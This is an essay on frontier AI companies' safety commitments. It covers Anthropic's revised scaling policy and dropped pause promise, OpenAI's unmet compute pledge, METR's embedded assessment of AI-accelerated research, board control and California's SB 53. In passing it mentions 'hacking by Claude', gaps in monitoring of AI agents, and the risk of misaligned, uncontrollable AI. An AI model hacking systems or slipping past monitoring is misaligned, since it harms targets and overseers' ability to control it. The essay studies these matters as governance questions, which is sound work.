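Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead resembles Alexander's Plan C, except that one company would pause instead of several. It shares Plan C's weakness, which is that a short lead would allow only a very short pause. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards but reserve the right to weaken them if rivals didn't follow. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

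### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, test results had been ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the evidence did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

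Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the old policy was doing harm because it put Anthropic under enormous pressure to find that no model had crossed any of the higher thresholds. Declaring that one had would have forced the company to stop, potentially for years. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he didn't want it to keep facing that temptation. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still have "some heft" because outsiders can verify more of them.

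The dispute is mostly about what Anthropic had led people to believe. In 2023 a critic complained on LessWrong that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by spring 2026 the market probability was about zero. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

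Hubinger now says he was correcting a claim about what the document contained, and never said the document wouldn't change. That is a fair reading of his first reply. But he also wrote in the same discussion that Anthropic had "already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances", and most people take a commitment to mean more than a description of current policy. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

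Few of the people arguing about version 3 want the old policy back. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They think dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception later. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but he still thinks the company should face consequences for breaking its word. That seems right, since a company that loses nothing by dropping a promise has little reason to be careful about making one.

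Habryka also says Anthropic staff told him the company would make its models secure against state-backed hackers, and would pause if it failed. Habryka, who calls his background in computer security amateur, told them this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Many of them replied that he should defer to the company's head of security. Anthropic then dropped the requirement. We have only Habryka's word for these conversations, but if he is right, an outsider predicted Anthropic's conduct better than the insiders did.

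Mowshowitz concluded that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". This is a little too strong, because Anthropic did commit to keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing risk reports, and outsiders can check whether the reports appear. It describes the pause well, though. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't expect any frontier lab to slow down significantly and unilaterally because of a policy like this. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, unless such a belief would lead the company to stop when a written policy would not.

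### Pushing the frontier

Anthropic had already disappointed some supporters in a similar way. In its early years, many people in AI safety believed it would stay close to the frontier without advancing it. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022, as a reason to worry less about the company, that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier".

Anthropic's public statements were weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it had held back the first Claude model and released it once the gap with other public models had narrowed. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted about six months, partly because Anthropic was reluctant to set off a race. Neither statement included a promise not to lead, though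 a reader could easily infer such a policy. By May 2025, Anthropic's RSP referred to managing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability".

So the charge of a broken promise depends on private conversations, and Habryka accepts that most of the evidence is private. Mowshowitz has a complaint that is easier to support. He says Anthropic should have known that people were choosing jobs and deciding whom to support based on this belief, and he saw no sign that anyone corrected it. Amodei has since explained, in an October reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reproduces, that he wants to lead because he has "learned repeatedly" that the race to the top works far better if the careful company is at the frontier. This is a reasonable explanation for changing course, but it doesn't help those who relied on the earlier impression.

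Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, collected these complaints in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He cites the frontier dispute, the changes to the RSP and the company's lobbying on AI laws. Critics object that the post sets no standard of comparison and mixes evidence with Samin's inferences about motive. The first objection matters because Anthropic might deserve every one of Samin's criticisms and still be more trustworthy than OpenAI. The second matters because the RSP's changelog is far better evidence than one person's recollection of a private talk, and neither can show that Anthropic's leaders meant to mislead anyone.

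### OpenAI's computing promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to controlling superintelligent AI. Sutskever and Leike led the team assigned to this work. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. Leike had made a similar complaint when he resigned.

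OpenAI never specified how much of the promised computing power the team would get each year, so it could in theory have delivered most of it towards the end. But it disbanded the team less than a year in. Anthropic at least announced that it was dropping its pause commitment and gave its reasons, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's shortfall from departing staff and reporters.

Judging companies by single promises can mislead, since critics naturally pick the worst ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is more systematic. It uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average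 was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

OpenAI's high score is consistent with what happened to its safety team, because the eight commitments did not include the computing promise. The study also measures disclosure, so a company that has excellent security but says nothing about it would score zero on security.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct over the previous year. He was reacting to a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that the company had shared with Congress. Amodei replied the next day. This table is based on Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange.

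| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research | Ordinary business, begun before he called for the industry to slow down |
| Version 3 of the RSP; a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
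| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, Calvin added that if OpenAI had done these nine things, Anthropic's staff would have treated them as proof of OpenAI's greed. Anyone inclined to defer to Anthropic can usefully ask how they would judge the same actions by OpenAI, and Anthropic's critics can ask whether they would be more lenient toward another company.

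Amodei answered with nine choices that he said had cost Anthropic money and improved safety:

- supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular
- strict filters against biological weapons
- delaying the release of Mythos-class models
- publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- a clash with the US Department of War
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies
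- publishing detailed reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The most striking example is Anthropic's delay of Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic finished training a Mythos-class model in February, when its defences against misuse for cyberattacks weren't ready, and held the model back for four months. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners until June, and they used the model to strengthen their own security. Four months is a long time in this industry, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have released the model sooner.

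Amodei acknowledges that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each of his nine choices. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he suspects that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. If so, those choices are weaker evidence that Anthropic is careful, because a less careful company might have done the same.

Several of the choices also address misuse more than loss of control. The biological filters, the Mythos delay and the ban on Chinese-controlled customers limit who can do what with a model, but they do little to prevent a company from building a system that nobody can control, which is the danger Coxon and Hubinger described. A company that holds back a public release can still use the model internally to build the next one, and four of Calvin's complaints are about Anthropic increasing its capacity to do that. The two lists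 are therefore compatible. Amodei's should reassure someone worried mainly about terrorists, but people whose main worry is misaligned superintelligence have more reason to focus on Calvin's.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run, which Zarkesh praised in November, bears more directly on loss of control because it can slow the arrival of more capable models. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but the delay shows that it could still choose to slow down.

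The strength of this signal depends on how long the delay lasts and how Anthropic uses its computing power in the meantime. A company that spent those months making its research methods more efficient might give up very little. Mowshowitz set a sensible standard for judging this when version 3 came out. He promised to admit that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

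Nate Soares, a long-standing advocate of halting the race to superintelligence who posts on LessWrong as So8res, argues that Anthropic still doesn't act on what its leaders say they believe. In September 2026 Amodei said that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). If he believes that, one would expect Anthropic to give up a great deal for that time.

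Amodei could reply that the benefit comes from the whole industry slowing down, which Anthropic can't bring about by stopping alone. This answers people who want a unilateral pause, but it doesn't fully answer Soares, who asks the company to do everything it can to change the conditions that make it race. By that standard, Anthropic's lobbying matters at least as much as its training schedule. Its support for SB 53 counts in its favour, but the draft bill counts against the company because, according to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

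## What outside evaluators found, and who can overrule the leaders

How much Anthropic should give up for extra time depends partly on how fast it is moving. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on the company's own account of its pace. Anthropic then let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. AI that helps build its successors could leave less time for safety work, and Anthropic's RSP includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration.

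### METR's estimate

METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

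Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records and staff, so a company determined to deceive it might have succeeded.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers improvement on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

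The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

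METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, that share means AI alone has raised its speed by a factor of about 1.8. The factor would be about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff gave a very different figure for their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. But anyone who used the staff's figure to measure the company's progress would have been badly misled, even if every employee answered honestly.

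### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended heavily on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

METR said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic about how fast Anthropic is moving. That is still an improvement, since METR doesn't profit from Claude and was free to reach conclusions Anthropic disliked. However, METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's reading.

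Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full version. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

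The company's reason for the redactions is plausible, because people who fear a race should not want Anthropic to publish instructions for going faster. But the same details are commercially valuable, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public rather than the company. A body that can keep secrets could resolve this by reading the full version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

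### The August risk report

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems.

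The private version was less certain. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

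So the public statement understated the acceleration, although it was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate at the time. The company denied having passed the threshold but didn't disclose its doubt about whether it already had. An outsider who deferred to the August statement would have been only slightly wrong about the speed, but could easily have concluded that the threshold was still far off.

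In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Part of the argument rested on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

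In both cases, as far as METR could tell, Anthropic's leaders were right about the risk, but METR found fault with how they argued for their conclusions. This supports deferring to the leaders' conclusions about models like these, but it is weaker evidence for deferring to them about future models. A careless argument will lead to the same conclusion as a careful one when a model is clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe, but the two are more likely to differ when a model is close to dangerous.

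Critics have also found the risk reports more useful than they expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical at first, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to. His approval assumes that the company isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's comparison partly tests that assumption. It revealed an omission that mattered, though not one that hid a catastrophe.

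On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not stating its official position, had already written that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have influenced Anthropic, but the company could have reached the same view on its own.

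In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI then widened the coverage. METR reported the gaps in October. It had found weaknesses in Anthropic's equivalent systems in March.

### The terms of access

In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive material. METR's November assessment shows how much a company can remove under such a right.

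OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if a warning concerns a model OpenAI is about to release.

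Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be expert and independent, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its standards are sensible, but it decides who meets them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid unnecessary fights with the company, even if it takes no money. METR is in a better position than most to resist this pressure, since it works with both companies and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

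Having several evaluators at one company should help, because they can check one another's judgment. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Redactions make it hard for anyone without the same access to repeat METR's analysis.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR reports to the public. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to train, it could publish its reasons, and the company's leaders could read them and train it anyway. METR's warning could still influence directors, staff, customers or legislators, but one of them would have to act on it.

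Anthropic does not have to stop even when it itself says it has met a threshold. Under version 3 of the RSP, the company's remaining promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's directors can overrule its chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of those directors. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, which is meant to leave them free to put the company's public mission ahead of profit. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and under the original design the trustees choose their successors.

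Writers on LessWrong have argued about how much of the board Anthropic's leaders control. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed.

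Fortune's account of the October 2026 filing for the share listing describes a single share, held through the seven co-founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

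This suggests that both sides of the forum dispute were partly right. Anthropic's leaders probably fill a minority of board seats through the founders' share, but the trust fills the majority. Whether the leaders could weaken the trust depends on the rules for amending it and on whether the founders' share counts in that vote.

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they can't force Anthropic to abandon a costly delay, which is an advantage for safety. But they also couldn't impose a delay if they wanted one. This makes the company's conduct depend more on the founders' judgment, which is reassuring only to people who already trust that judgment.

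One forum commenter trusts Anthropic's current leaders but still wants a mechanism that binds them. This is reasonable, because the leaders may change their minds under pressure, as they did about the promise to pause, and they may be replaced. Three remaining founders would be enough to keep control, even without Amodei.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the foundation's safety committee would be able to halt the release of a model. On paper, that is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. But the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members at the time, so the committee was not very independent of the company.

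The legal power to remove a leader can also fail in practice. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but staff and investors reversed the decision within days. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they elected directors who dismissed Amodei. Most of the staff joined because they believed in the founders' strategy, and many own shares. Trustees who expect a dismissal to be reversed may not attempt one.

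### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main law on catastrophic risk that applies to both companies. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

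The law leaves the most important decisions to the companies, which choose the thresholds in their frameworks and the safeguards that go with them. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The law doesn't require outside audits, and no state official has to approve a model before its release. A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company worth about $1 trillion, though the publicity might matter.

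This strengthens Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's separate compliance framework. If the law holds a company to the framework it publishes to comply, stronger promises in another document, such as the RSP, may have less legal force. The gap Calvin pointed to concerns the internal use of models, which is also where METR found the acceleration.

Several federal proposals would mainly give the public and the government more information. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would advise senior officials and the companies directly. A well-funded agency could read what METR had to redact, but if it could only give advice, the company would still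 make the final decision.

Amodei has proposed something stronger, a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to White's letter, this was one of five principles for AI safety legislation that he set out in an essay in early December. The limit would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it would answer the company's main reason for not slowing down alone. But somebody outside the companies would have to measure their speed, and METR's wide range of estimates shows how hard that would be.

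Anthropic's leaked draft bill had made some of its critics doubt that the company wanted strong rules. Mowshowitz described the draft as a variation on an existing federal proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Calvin objected that the draft would apparently have stopped states from blocking dangerous deployments while setting a very high bar for the federal government to block them. Mowshowitz was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

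In its favour, the draft envisaged a federal power to block a model, which SB 53 does not give California. But a power that officials can almost never use does not justify taking away fifty states' freedom to pass something better. A company that expects to be regulated also has an obvious interest in one lenient rule instead of many strict ones.

Amodei took responsibility for how Anthropic handled the draft and said that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. He wrote that a company of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism almost daily. His reply to Calvin is gracious, but it doesn't answer the objection about states, which concerns what the bill would have done rather than how Anthropic presented it.

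### Who should be able to change the rules

Some defenders of the labs oppose binding rules because they think rules written now are likely to be wrong. The history of the RSP supports this view. If Congress had turned the 2023 version into law, the companies might now be spending heavily on the wrong protections, and correcting the mistake could have taken years.

But this argument supports making rules easy to revise, and someone other than the companies could revise them. Anthropic could require the trust's consent before weakening a safeguard in the RSP, instead of only consulting it, or a regulator could have to approve such changes across the industry. Leaders who found a rule unworkable would then have to persuade someone who would not profit from dropping it. This would also reduce the temptation Karnofsky saw in the old policy to find that no model had crossed a threshold.

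SB 53 contains a very modest version of this idea. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, and the legislature decides whether to act.

Outside control has its own risks. Regulators may move too slowly or know too little, and embedded evaluators can help only with the lack of knowledge. Officials may also want things from AI companies that have nothing to do with safety, as Anthropic's clash with the Department of War suggests. Trustees who oversee a company have fewer political motives than government officials, but they have no authority over its rivals.
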